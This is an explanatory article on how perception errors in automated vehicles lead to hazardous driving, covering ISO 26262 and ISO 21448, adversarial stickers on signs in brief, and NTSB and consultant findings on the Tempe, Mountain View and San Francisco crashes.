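# Perception errors in autonomous vehicles: safety failures and deliberate attacks

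## From camera image to driving path: how a perception error becomes a hazard

An automated vehicle drives using a continuously updated description of its surroundings, which its software builds from cameras, radar, maps and often lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. A perception error is a wrong output from the software that interprets the sensor data. The software may miss an object, report one that is not there, misclassify it or put it in the wrong place. An error becomes dangerous when it leads to hazardous behaviour, meaning vehicle motion that could harm someone in the situation at hand. Weather, light, broken parts and the limits of the software can all cause perception errors, as can people who deliberately alter a scene. Engineers usually treat accidental errors as a safety problem and deliberate ones as a security problem.

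It is awkward to classify perception errors as either safety failures or attacks, because both can have the same effect. For example, low sun shines into a car's camera at a junction, and the software misses the stop sign. The next day the light is good, but the software misses the sign again because somebody has put a sticker on it with a pattern designed to make the software fail. Both times, the planning software receives a description of the junction without a stop sign, and the car may well cross the line at the same speed and on the same path. Should those who judge the car's safety treat the two errors differently because only one was caused deliberately?

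A car that fails to detect a stop sign may still stop, depending partly on how its software processes the camera data and controls the car.

### The chain from sensor to steering

Most published designs divide the driving task into modules. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, lists four. Perception identifies what surrounds the vehicle, localization works out where the vehicle is, planning selects the next manoeuvre and path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and braking.

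The sensors have different weaknesses. A camera records the colour and texture needed to recognise signs and traffic lights, but a flat image gives distance only indirectly, and poor lighting degrades it. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. Light travels at a known speed *c*, so an echo that returns after a time *t* comes from a distance of *ct*/2; for an object 200 metres away, *t* is about 1.3 millionths of a second. Pulses sent in many directions produce a "point cloud", a three-dimensional set of measured points. Lidar works by day and by night but does not record colour. Chi, Msahli and colleagues write in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World* that rain, snow and fog can impair lidar, while millimetre-wave radar penetrates rain and snow and measures distances up to about 200 metres.

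Next, a neural network detects and classifies objects. It takes a camera frame or a lidar scan and outputs a set of boxes, each with a class ("car", "pedestrian", "stop sign") and a confidence score. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, so an object that scores slightly too low is missing from the output. Developers also have to trade accuracy against speed. Chi and colleagues describe single-stage detectors, which locate and classify objects in one fast pass, and region-proposal detectors, which first pick out candidate areas and are more accurate but need much more computation. Slower detection leaves planning and control less time to react.

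A single frame says little about motion, and detectors flicker. Tracking therefore links the boxes from successive frames into a "track", a record of one object's position and speed over time. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which works in two steps. It first extrapolates where the object should be by now, and then corrects that figure by a fraction *K* of its difference from the new measurement:

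new estimate = extrapolated position + *K* × (measured position − extrapolated position)

If the extrapolation gives 30 metres, the detector gives 35 and *K* is 0.2, the new estimate is 31 metres. When no detection matches a track, the tracker typically keeps extrapolating it for a while before deleting it.

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one picture, before tracking in some designs and after it in others. Guesmi and Shafique describe systems in which one network processes the camera images and another processes the point cloud, and a further network or a set of fixed rules merges the results. The core assumption is that at least one sensor will be reliable under most conditions. Fusion also depends on timing. In *SoK*, a survey that traces sensor attacks through the whole vehicle, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) delayed the lidar data in a widely used fusion network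 by one second, and the network missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

The perception software outputs a "world model". *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) treats a list of nearby road users and other movable objects as its typical form. A prediction module estimates how each object will move, for example that a cyclist will keep going or a car will merge. Localization estimates the vehicle's own position, often by matching sensor data against a high-definition map, a survey of the road detailed enough to place the vehicle in its lane. The planner searches for a path that keeps clear of the predicted positions, obeys the traffic rules and makes progress, and the controller follows that path until the next one arrives a fraction of a second later.

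### Models that merge the steps

Newer designs remove some or all of these boundaries. An end-to-end model is a single network that maps sensor data directly to a trajectory or control commands. Its developers train it on recorded human driving or by trial and error in simulation. A vision-language-action model is built around a large model trained on both images and text. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write the general form as *a* = *H*(*F*(*x*)), where *x* is the input (images, lidar points, a spoken or written instruction, the car's own speed), *F* is the vision-language model, and *H* converts the model's internal state into an action *a*, such as a series of waypoints. They distinguish single-model designs from "dual-system" designs, in which the large model supplies slow, high-level guidance and a separate planner computes the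 trajectory and enforces physical limits.

The usual argument for merging the modules into one network is that errors accumulate from one module to the next. Hu and colleagues describe how later stages amplify perception noise, and *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) lists this accumulation among the main faults of modular designs. But a merged system may give engineers no object list to inspect. When a modular car runs a stop sign, engineers can use its logs to find out whether the detector missed the sign or the planner failed to respond to it. This is much harder with a single network, and Hu and colleagues call the earlier end-to-end models largely "black boxes". Language models can at least print a rationale, but it doesn't prove what produced the action. Zhang and colleagues leave end-to-end driving out of their analysis, so the account of error propagation below applies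 most securely to modular vehicles.

### Four kinds of error and the mistakes they cause

Hoss and colleagues sort the uncertainty in a world model into existence, classification and state. A system can make an existence error by missing a real object or by detecting one that isn't there, so there are four kinds of error in all.

When the perception system misses an object (a false negative), the planner does not brake for it. If the object is a pedestrian or a stopped car in the lane, the result can be a collision. If it is a stop sign or a red light, the immediate result is a traffic violation, and whether anyone is harmed depends on the cross traffic. Zhang and colleagues treat the removal of a nearby obstacle from the system's perception as one of the most direct ways a perception error can cause a collision. They count sign errors as indirect because they are dangerous only in particular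 scenes.

A false positive, or "ghost", is a detected object that is not there. It causes the opposite mistake, making the car brake or swerve unnecessarily, at some risk to whoever is following. The planner has time to wait for better data if the ghost is far down the road, but must respond immediately if it is a few metres ahead. Prediction can make a more distant ghost urgent too. In a case that Zhang and colleagues work through, a false vehicle appears at medium range and moves. The prediction module extrapolates its path into the car's own lane, and the planner brakes hard to avoid the predicted conflict.

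Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist can be dangerous even though the car should avoid both, because the system uses the class to predict motion, and cyclists move faster than pedestrians and keep to different parts of the road. The tracker also uses the class. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this on nuScenes, a data set of recorded real-world driving, by changing the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle". The tracker opened a new track for the motorcycle and, after half a second of wrong labels, deleted the car's track and its history. The new track held too little motion data for the prediction module to start, so for a time the system had no forecast for a car that its sensors were still recording. Zhang and colleagues note that how far this result applies to other systems depends on their tracker and predictor.

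A car that misjudges an object's position follows a path that fits a scene slightly different from the real one. An error in speed has the same effect because it soon becomes an error in position. The size of the resulting detour is a poor guide to the harm, as two examples in Li and Yang's *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) illustrate. In one, the car perceives a traffic cone slightly to one side of its true position, makes a small detour and hits it. In the other, the misperceived cone forces a long detour that is merely inefficient.

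Position errors can also start with the vehicle's estimate of its own position. *Deep Multi-Task Learning for Joint Localization, Perception, and Prediction* (2021) describes how a localization error misaligns the map with the lidar scan and gives the planner a false layout of the fixed parts of the scene. When Zhang and colleagues shifted the car's estimated position by less than a metre, one resulting forecast showed another vehicle accelerating towards the car.

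### Why many errors do no harm

Detectors make mistakes constantly, but most never affect braking. Tracking objects across frames filters out many of them. The tracker keeps a car that disappears for one frame and returns in the next, and it may never start a track for a false detection that lasts a single frame. Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, also smooths trajectories before prediction and may make no forecast for an object that is hardly moving, so jitter in a parked car's measured position does not lead to a prediction that the car will pull away. These methods work against brief errors, but low sun may last for the whole approach to a junction, and a sticker stays on the sign, so the tracker may have no good frame to fall back on.

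Another sensor can help instead. If the camera misses a truck, the lidar may still return a dense cluster of points from it. Lidar is less help with the stop sign, because it can confirm that a plate stands at the roadside but cannot read the colour or the lettering. A map that records the sign gives better protection. When Zhang and colleagues trace a misread sign to a broken traffic rule, they specify that the car has no map data to contradict the camera. Maps don't provide this protection for temporary signs or signs put up since the last survey.

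Other errors stay uncorrected and still change nothing, because they have no bearing on the manoeuvre. Missing an obstacle behind a car that is moving forward is far less serious than missing one in front, as Li and Yang point out, and they give the idea a mathematical form. They model the planner as picking the action *a* with the highest expected utility, that is, the average of a utility *U*(*s*, *a*) over the possible states *s* of the world, weighted by the probabilities that perception assigns to them. Let *p* be the true distribution of states and *q* the one that perception supplies. The error then changes the planner's preference for the correct action *a*\* over an alternative *a* by

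∫ (*q*(*s*) − *p*(*s*)) · (*U*(*s*, *a*\*) − *U*(*s*, *a*)) d*s*

Only the part of the error that contributes to this integral can change the plan. Li and Yang call this part the planning-critical error and the rest the planning-invariant error.

In their worked example, a car two metres wide is in the middle of a six-metre road, so it covers the strip from −1 to 1 metre. A cone lies outside that strip, between −3 and −2. Driving on has a cost of 10 if the cone is in the strip and 0 if it is not, while a hard stop has a cost of 5 either way. With correct perception, driving on is better by 5. If perception misplaces the cone by two metres, between −1 and 0, driving on appears to have a cost of 10 and the integral is −10. Stopping then seems better by 5, so the car brakes hard for a cone that is not in its way. If the error is five metres and puts the cone between 2 and 3, on the far side,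 the integral is zero and the car correctly drives on. A detector score based on distance alone would rate the five-metre error as worse, even though only the two-metre error changes what the car does.

Small errors can still be dangerous. *EMPERROR* (2024) modelled the error patterns of three camera-based detectors and used them to search for plausible mistakes that would cause a planner trained to imitate human driving to fail. Minor detection errors were enough to produce unsafe behaviour. A learned planner can react sharply to inputs unlike those in its training data, and its developers cannot inspect its utilities directly, as is possible in the cone example.

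### Who is driving, and where

A person may be the last chance to correct a perception error. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the levels the industry uses: no automation (Level 0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full automation (5). For perception errors, the important division is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 feature controls both steering and speed, but according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, the driver must monitor the road and be ready to take over at any time. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the entire driving task while it is engaged. A person must still take over on request at Level 3, but at Levels 4 and 5 the system must be able to reach a safe state without human help.

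The consequences of a missed stop sign therefore depend on the level of automation in use. Under Level 2, an attentive driver can notice the sign and brake, so the error leads to hazardous behaviour only if the driver also misses the sign or fails to respond, whereas a driverless taxi has no driver to catch the error. However, the levels describe designed roles, and SAE International explicitly states that a driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver. Each level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip. Automatic emergency braking depends on much the same perception but falls outside the scale because it intervenes only for a moment.

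Every feature below Level 5 also has an operational design domain, which Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* describes as when and where the feature "is specifically designed to function". The domain covers roads, weather, speeds and times. A draft United Nations regulation requires manufacturers to state the domain's geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and expected road users, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) by the law firm Sidley. A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

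Low sun falls under lighting. If the manufacturer includes it in the domain, missing a sign in the glare is a shortfall under conditions the car was supposed to handle (the safety standards call this a "functional insufficiency"). If the manufacturer excludes it, the car needs a way to recognise the glare and end the trip or hand over control. The sticker doesn't fit as easily under any of those headings, unless we stretch "road conditions" to cover it, and it can appear on a clear day when conditions are well within the domain.

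## Perception errors with no attacker: malfunctions and functional insufficiencies

Two safety standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover perception errors that nobody caused on purpose. ISO 26262 applies when something in the vehicle's electronics or software is broken, such as a camera's image sensor. ISO 21448 applies when everything works as built but the vehicle is still not safe enough in some situation, such as when low sun hides a stop sign from a working camera.

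### Faults and malfunctions

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), describes functional safety, the subject of ISO 26262, as the absence of unreasonable risk from the "malfunctioning behaviour" of electrical and electronic systems. A system malfunctions when it deviates from its specification. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) summarises the three terms that ISO 26262 uses for this. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a part or a system fail. An error is a difference between a computed or measured value and the correct one. A failure occurs when a fault ends an intended behaviour. Suppose a bit flips in a memory chip and turns a stored distance of 6 metres into 70. The flipped bit is the fault, the 70 is the error, and the failure occurs when the emergency brake does not engage.

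Some failures are random, such as when hardware wears out. Others are systematic, meaning that a mistake in design or code causes them whenever the same circumstances recur. Engineers have long dealt with both. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual protections: error-correcting codes, watchdog monitors that detect when a program stalls, and duplicate components.

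### Working as built and still unsafe

Safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, is the term ISO (2022) uses for the absence of unreasonable risk in a system without such faults. The risk comes from a functional insufficiency, which is either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) gives examples of each. The specification is insufficient if engineers specify too little braking for some situation, or choose an object detector whose range is too short for the roads where the car will drive. A detector that misses too many of the obstacles in front of it has a performance insufficiency.

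A trained network can be unsafe even when it has no faults, because nobody writes down the rules by which it recognises a stop sign. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network's outputs match the labels on example images, and the car's computer then does arithmetic with those numbers. When the network misses a sign in low sun, the processor and memory may have worked correctly, and the program may be exactly as the developers wrote it. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that developers can specify the training data, the network's architecture and the score that training optimises, but that these choices only partly determine the result. Two networks with the same score can have completely different weaknesses, which may not be obvious.

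Duplicate hardware doesn't help when a network misses a sign, since a second processor running the same network will miss it too. A system built differently might see it. Fu and colleagues ran three open-source driving systems through the same simulated traffic and found 42 wrong outputs, 23 of which were missed objects. In one run, Baidu's Apollo detected a crossing cyclist only after the bicycle had passed through the car's path, while Autoware.Auto, generally the less capable system, detected it earlier. The comparison is rough because none of the three systems was steering, and two were not designed for a city crossroads. Autoware.Auto was a parking demonstration, and the third system, openpilot, is for highways.

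Functional insufficiencies also appear to be more common than faults on real roads. Fu and colleagues reviewed more than 2,500 disengagements (occasions when a test car left automated mode) that companies reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles for 2021, and found that insufficiencies caused five times as many as faults did. The ratio is approximate because the companies write these reports themselves, some in much more detail than others. The same researchers watched just over ten hours of test drives in 32 public videos and counted 71 driving scenarios with wrong outputs. They judged that 62 of these could have become dangerous if the driver had not taken over or if other road users had behaved differently.

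ISO concedes that a network that misses stop signs could be said to have a systematic fault, like any other design mistake. It still separates functional insufficiencies from faults because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe. The standard's measures target deviations from that function, so they do little for one that is inadequate to begin with. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, a 2025 proposal, criticises the separation, arguing that engineers must now keep two sets of activities and documents in step. It also reports finding no way to validate the safety concepts that ISO 26262 requires when the sensors are noisy.

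### From an unfamiliar sign to a missed stop

ISO 21448 describes a causal chain from functional insufficiency to hazardous behaviour. The insufficiency has no effect until a specific condition of the driving scenario, called a triggering condition, activates it. The component then gives a wrong output, which the standard calls an output insufficiency. That output, alone or together with wrong outputs from other components, may contribute to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle.

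Abrecht and colleagues at the German car-parts supplier Bosch illustrate the chain with a sign that requires drivers to stop but that the network has never seen. It could be a sign at a customs post. The safety concern, their term for the source of an insufficiency, is that the training data contained no similar signs. The insufficiency is the network's inability to recognise such signs. The triggering condition is the sign's appearance on the road, and the output insufficiency is the network's failure to recognise it correctly. The planner receives no instruction to stop, and the car drives on.

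Suppose the network mistakes the unfamiliar sign for an ordinary stop sign. The output is still wrong, but the car stops as it should, so Abrecht and colleagues do not count this as hazardous behaviour. An assessor who looked only at how the car drove would miss the error. The gap in the training data remains, though, and the next unfamiliar sign may look like one that gives the car priority.

Whether a perception error causes harm can also depend on how long it lasts. Czarnecki and Kuwajima, of the University of Waterloo and the car-parts maker Denso, argue that ISO's model lacks a way to describe errors that unfold over time. One missed frame may briefly interrupt the braking, and the car can compensate by braking harder afterwards, but a miss that persists as the car approaches an obstacle leaves no room to recover. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* stops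 in a distance of *v*²/2*a*. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, that is about 32 metres with gentle braking at 3 m/s² and about 12 metres with hard braking at 8 m/s². Ignoring delays in the computer and brakes, the car can still stop at the line by braking hard if the network recognises the stop sign up to 1.4 seconds after the car has passed the point for gentle braking.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose working backwards from dangerous vehicle motion to the patterns of error that could cause it, such as the total time a detector misses an obstacle during an approach. They also distinguish conditions that affect sensor input from conditions that affect whether harm follows. The colour of a stopped car may cause the detector to miss it but doesn't affect how severe a crash would be. Slippery asphalt lengthens the stopping distance without changing the camera image, so it cannot be a triggering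 condition for the camera. An obstacle's presence affects both sensor input and whether harm follows.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft of the standard, divides them into known scenarios that are not hazardous (Area 1), known hazardous scenarios (Area 2), unknown hazardous scenarios (Area 3) and unknown scenarios that are not hazardous (Area 4). A clean stop sign in daylight belongs in Area 1 if the car reliably stops for it. A junction where the developers have seen low sun hide the sign belongs in Area 2. If nobody has thought of the customs sign, it belongs in Area 3 when the car drives past it and in Area 4 when the network happens to mistake it for a stop sign.

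Developers can work through Area 2 case by case. They retrain the network, add a sensor or remove the scenario from the operational design domain, and then test again. They can't do this with Area 3, because nobody can write a test for a scenario nobody has thought of. ISO 21448 requires them to show that the residual risk, which remains after all improvements, is acceptable for unknown scenarios as well. They have to show this statistically. If a fleet drives *n* kilometres without a dangerous event, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate of such events is about 3/*n* per kilometre. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives one undesired event per million kilometres as an example target. Supporting that figure would take about three million kilometres without such an event.

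The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same and that the test kilometres resemble those the cars will drive later. Abrecht and colleagues doubt the second assumption because many rare situations may together be too likely to ignore, even though each hardly ever occurs in a test, and because the roads change as new kinds of vehicle appear.

Simulation can find some of the missing scenarios more cheaply. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that lays out scenes with features such as clutter, narrow passages and hidden objects, runs a navigation program through them, and flags an Area 3 scenario when the program violates a safety limit. Once flagged, the scenario is known, so developers can treat it like any other in Area 2. Such a search doesn't show how many dangerous scenarios it missed, and it can find only those the simulator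 can represent.

ISO 21448 therefore also applies after the car goes on sale. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises the standard's nine clauses of required activities, which run from the initial design through modification and validation to the monitoring of cars in the field. Monitoring can catch an unknown hazard only after customers have encountered it. For Level 3 and above, the standard suggests dividing a risk limit for the whole vehicle into performance targets for components, but it "stays vague on how to accomplish that", according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*. In October 2025 ISO marked the 2022 edition for revision.

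### Where a network's weaknesses come from

Abrecht and colleagues list fourteen safety concerns for perception networks and group them by source.

| Source | Safety concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The open world | Limits on how precisely anyone can specify the operational design domain; incomplete coverage of it by data; change over time | Electric scooters appear on the roads, and a detector with no such class generally reports the rider as a pedestrian |
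| Data and data sets | Leakage between training and test data; poor labels; biases; mismatch between development data and the data in use | Nearly identical frames from one video end up in both the training set and the test set, which makes the test result unreliable |
| The network itself | Side effects of choices made in training; unreliable confidence figures; brittleness; incomprehensibility | A standard training score does not take into account that mistaking a person for road is worse than mistaking a bus for a truck |
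| Analysis and evaluation | Gaps between intended, specified and actual behaviour; metrics that ignore safety; unknown outputs in rare cases | An average score gives a distant object the same weight as one directly ahead |

The concerns about the open world and evaluation apply to any perception component, while those about data and the network are specific to deep learning. Some of the authors had published a list of nine concerns in 2020 and extended it after discussions with safety engineers. The list is therefore based on expert judgement and does not show how often each concern leads to an error on the road. Abrecht and colleagues accept that the concerns overlap.

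They deliberately leave remedies out of the list. The same wrong output can have different causes, and each may need a different remedy. If the system misses a sign, the training set may have lacked that type of sign, annotators may have labelled such signs carelessly, or the network may recognise the sign reliably except in a certain light. More images of the sign would help in the first case but might do nothing in the second.

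### Brittleness

A network that fails on a familiar sign because of the light may be brittle, meaning that changes to the input can cause large changes in the output even when they do not alter the meaning of the scene. Abrecht and colleagues cite earlier research in which pasting a guitar over a picture of a monkey led a network to detect a person. As this example shows, such changes can be large and easy for people to notice.

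Abrecht and colleagues name illumination, weather and sensor noise as natural causes of perception errors, and in the same sentence they list adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. Any of the four can make a detector miss a stop sign that a human driver would easily read. Their introductory example of the causal chain uses an adversarial patch as the triggering condition, although ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope.

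Abrecht and colleagues also count flicker, which trackers have to smooth out, as a form of brittleness. If the threshold for reporting an object is 0.5 and a sign scores 0.56, 0.47, 0.53 and 0.44 in four successive frames, the detector reports the sign only in the first and third.

The evidence that Abrecht and colleagues cite suggests that these errors don't all come from one weakness that developers could repair once. Adversarial training, in which developers train a network on inputs designed to fool it, can make the network worse on ordinary images or less robust to some kinds of natural corruption. Sensor fusion is less specific and may help against both adversarial inputs and flicker.

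Some errors in bad light come from a performance insufficiency in the camera rather than from a brittle network. If low sun overexposes the part of the image where the sign should be, the camera has not recorded the sign, and no network could recover it from that frame. If the lettering is still legible in the recorded image and the network misses it anyway, the network is brittle. The sign is missing from the object list in both cases, so engineers need the stored image to tell the two errors apart.

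### Four cases near the boundary

A cracked lens, a dirty lens, a software bug and a gap in the training data can each make a car miss the same object. Possenti and colleagues sort camera, lidar and radar problems by root cause into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic" (combined) problems. They class hardware, calibration and software problems as faults in the strict sense of ISO 26262, and place environmental ones under ISO 21448.

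A cracked lens is damaged hardware, so it falls under ISO 26262. The fit is slightly awkward because the series covers electrical and electronic systems, and a lens is glass. ISO mentions the windscreen's optical properties as a consideration under ISO 21448 when a camera is behind it, so a crack in the windscreen directly in front of the camera could fall under either standard.

Mud on the lens breaks nothing, and wiping it off restores the picture. Possenti and colleagues classify dirt and ice as environmental, which places them under ISO 21448. But if the car has a lens washer and its pump has failed, the mud is a triggering condition and the failed pump is a fault. The car would have seen the sign if either had been absent. Possenti and colleagues created the synergistic category for such interactions. They have also released 94 software routines that add the symptoms of all five categories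 to recorded sensor data, so that others can test their software. So far they have published sample images and scans, but not measurements of how much each symptom harms detection.

A bug in the camera's firmware that corrupts every hundredth frame is a systematic fault, and ISO 26262 applies. Bugs in the training software are harder to classify. If such a bug mislabels some of the training images, the program in the finished car still contains no bug and runs as its developers intended. Abrecht and colleagues would list the mislabeling under poor labels, a source of functional insufficiency, even though a programming error caused it.

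The vehicle type missing from the training data can be classed as a functional insufficiency or a systematic fault, depending on what the developers specified. If they did not list electric scooters among the things the car must recognise, the specification is insufficient. If they listed scooters but the network learned them badly from too few examples, its performance is insufficient. If the specification required scooter images in the training set and somebody forgot to include them, one could reasonably call that departure from the specification a systematic fault.

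Engineers can address a fault by repairing it or by adding a monitor that detects it and switches to a backup. A monitor that only looks for broken parts will never report an insufficiency, which instead requires better data, a different kind of sensor or a narrower operational design domain.

### Components without a safety rating

Separating the two standards can leave some perception software with too little scrutiny. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S0 to S3), how often the car is exposed to the situation (E1 to E4) and how hard it would be for people to control the outcome (C0 to C3). These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. If no rating is zero, the standard's table gives the same result as adding the three numbers: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is labelled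 QM ("quality management") and requires only ordinary quality control.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm argue that many engineers wrongly take a QM label to mean that a component cannot cause harm. Their example is a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception software wrongly places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, and the car offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something. They rate the unintended activation S2, E2 and C2 under ISO 26262, which adds up to 6 and gives QM. The same S2 and C2 ratings require further analysis under ISO 21448, because severity and controllability are both above zero.

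Much of the difference comes from how the standards handle rare situations. In ISO 26262, low exposure can reduce the rating from the start. With the same severity and controllability, a more frequent situation would rate A at E3 or B at E4. The first screening step in ISO 21448 ignores exposure, and engineers consider frequency later, when they estimate the residual risk. The ISO 26262 rating also depends on the driver. In a driverless car nobody could take over, so the controllability class would rise to C3 and the same event would rate A.

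Abbaspour and colleagues did not measure how often the software makes this mistake. They assume that the residual risk exceeds the acceptable limit and derive requirements from that assumption, so their example shows that a QM component can contribute to a crash, but not how likely a crash is. One of their sample requirements allows the software a single wrong judgement about its surroundings in ten hours of driving. At 100 km/h, that is one error in 1,000 kilometres, a thousand times their target rate of one undesired event per million kilometres. To meet the target, the driver and the other parts of the system would have to prevent 999 of every 1,000 such errors from causing harm.

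## Crashes and recalls in which a perception error led to a dangerous path

Two fatal crashes occurred in the United States in March 2018, one in Tempe, Arizona, and one in Mountain View, California. In both, the software made a misjudgement that neither the person in the driver's seat nor the rest of the system compensated for. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that looks for the causes of accidents but does not assign legal blame, investigated both crashes.

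### Tempe: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV testing an experimental driving system for Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. An operator was in the driver's seat. According to a timeline based on the car's recorded data in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash, and the software tracked her until impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

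| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
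| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. It normally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. It gave no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so after a new label it usually treated the woman as stationary again. If the label lasted, it predicted that she would travel along the lane next to the car's, even though the sensors were recording her moving towards the car's lane. Zhang and colleagues later produced a similar failure on recorded data when they relabelled a car as a motorcycle.

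Uber's perception software supplied the wrong labels, which became dangerous because of how the prediction software handled a change of label. Uber later changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its label changes. Even with a correct label, the software might not have predicted the crossing, because it gave pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalkers, and the driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. In ISO 21448's terms, that points to an insufficient specification rather than a fault.

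Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. At 72 km/h (20 m/s), the car would travel about 26 metres in the 1.4 seconds it took to reach full braking, then another 16 metres before stopping. To stop short of the woman, it had to begin braking about 2.1 seconds before impact, but at that moment the software was predicting a bicycle riding along the next lane.

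The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to suppress braking for one second after that, while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over, because the company worried that false alarms would cause needless violent braking. The operator got no alert when this second began. By the time it ended, the car could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, and in that case the software was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually rather than apply maximum braking. The car was travelling at about 63 km/h when it hit her.

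The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with the factory braking active. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. These results are probably a best case, since Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

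The operator looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it, so nearly all the label changes happened while she was looking away. NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause. The contributing causes included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its failure to counter "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. They also included the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. NTSB listed the misclassification in its findings, as a known kind of limitation whose risk Uber had failed to manage, but did not include it in the statement of probable cause.

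### Mountain View: a gap between lanes taken for a lane

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, a Level 2 feature, drove into the end of a highway barrier in Mountain View, and the driver died. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) covers the crash. According to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, a trade-press account of the agency's findings, the car's software lost the lane lines and began following lines to the left, which led into the gore, the area of road that separates diverging lanes. About 3.5 seconds before the crash the software found a clear line again, but by then the car was nearly centred in the gore and tracking the wide painted lines on both sides of it.

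The software correctly detected these lines, which were ordinary highway paint, but steered as if the space between them were a lane. One can call this a perception error, because the software misinterpreted what the lines marked, or a planning error, because it followed them without establishing that traffic could use the space between them. Researchers have since used specially designed road markings to misdirect lane-keeping software, but this crash happened without anyone altering the road.

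The car also gave no collision warning and did not brake automatically. The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* reports the NTSB's finding that Tesla had not designed its collision avoidance to detect a crash attenuator, the crushable barrier in front of the divider. Better lane detection would have kept the car away from the attenuator but would not have let the car recognise it.

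As in Tempe, the NTSB attributed the crash partly to the person in the driver's seat, who was distracted by a game on his phone, relied too heavily on Autopilot, and neither braked nor steered away. The agency also criticised Tesla for monitoring drivers' attention by measuring the force they applied to the steering wheel. An earlier crash had damaged the attenuator, which made this crash more severe, and the agency concluded that the driver would probably have survived if California's transport officials had repaired it.

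### San Francisco: a front collision taken for a side collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the lane of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and then dragged her about six metres. Cruise (2024) released a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired to find the root cause.

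The taxi tracked the woman accurately as she crossed its lane and stopped in the next one. It eventually predicted paths for her and the Nissan that would collide, but the planning software checked only whether either of them would enter the taxi's path. The Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h, 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. As she tumbled over the Nissan, the taxi classified and tracked her only intermittently. The software finally reacted to an unidentified object in the road ahead. It ordered braking a quarter of a second before contact, which slowed the taxi only from 31 to 30 km/h.

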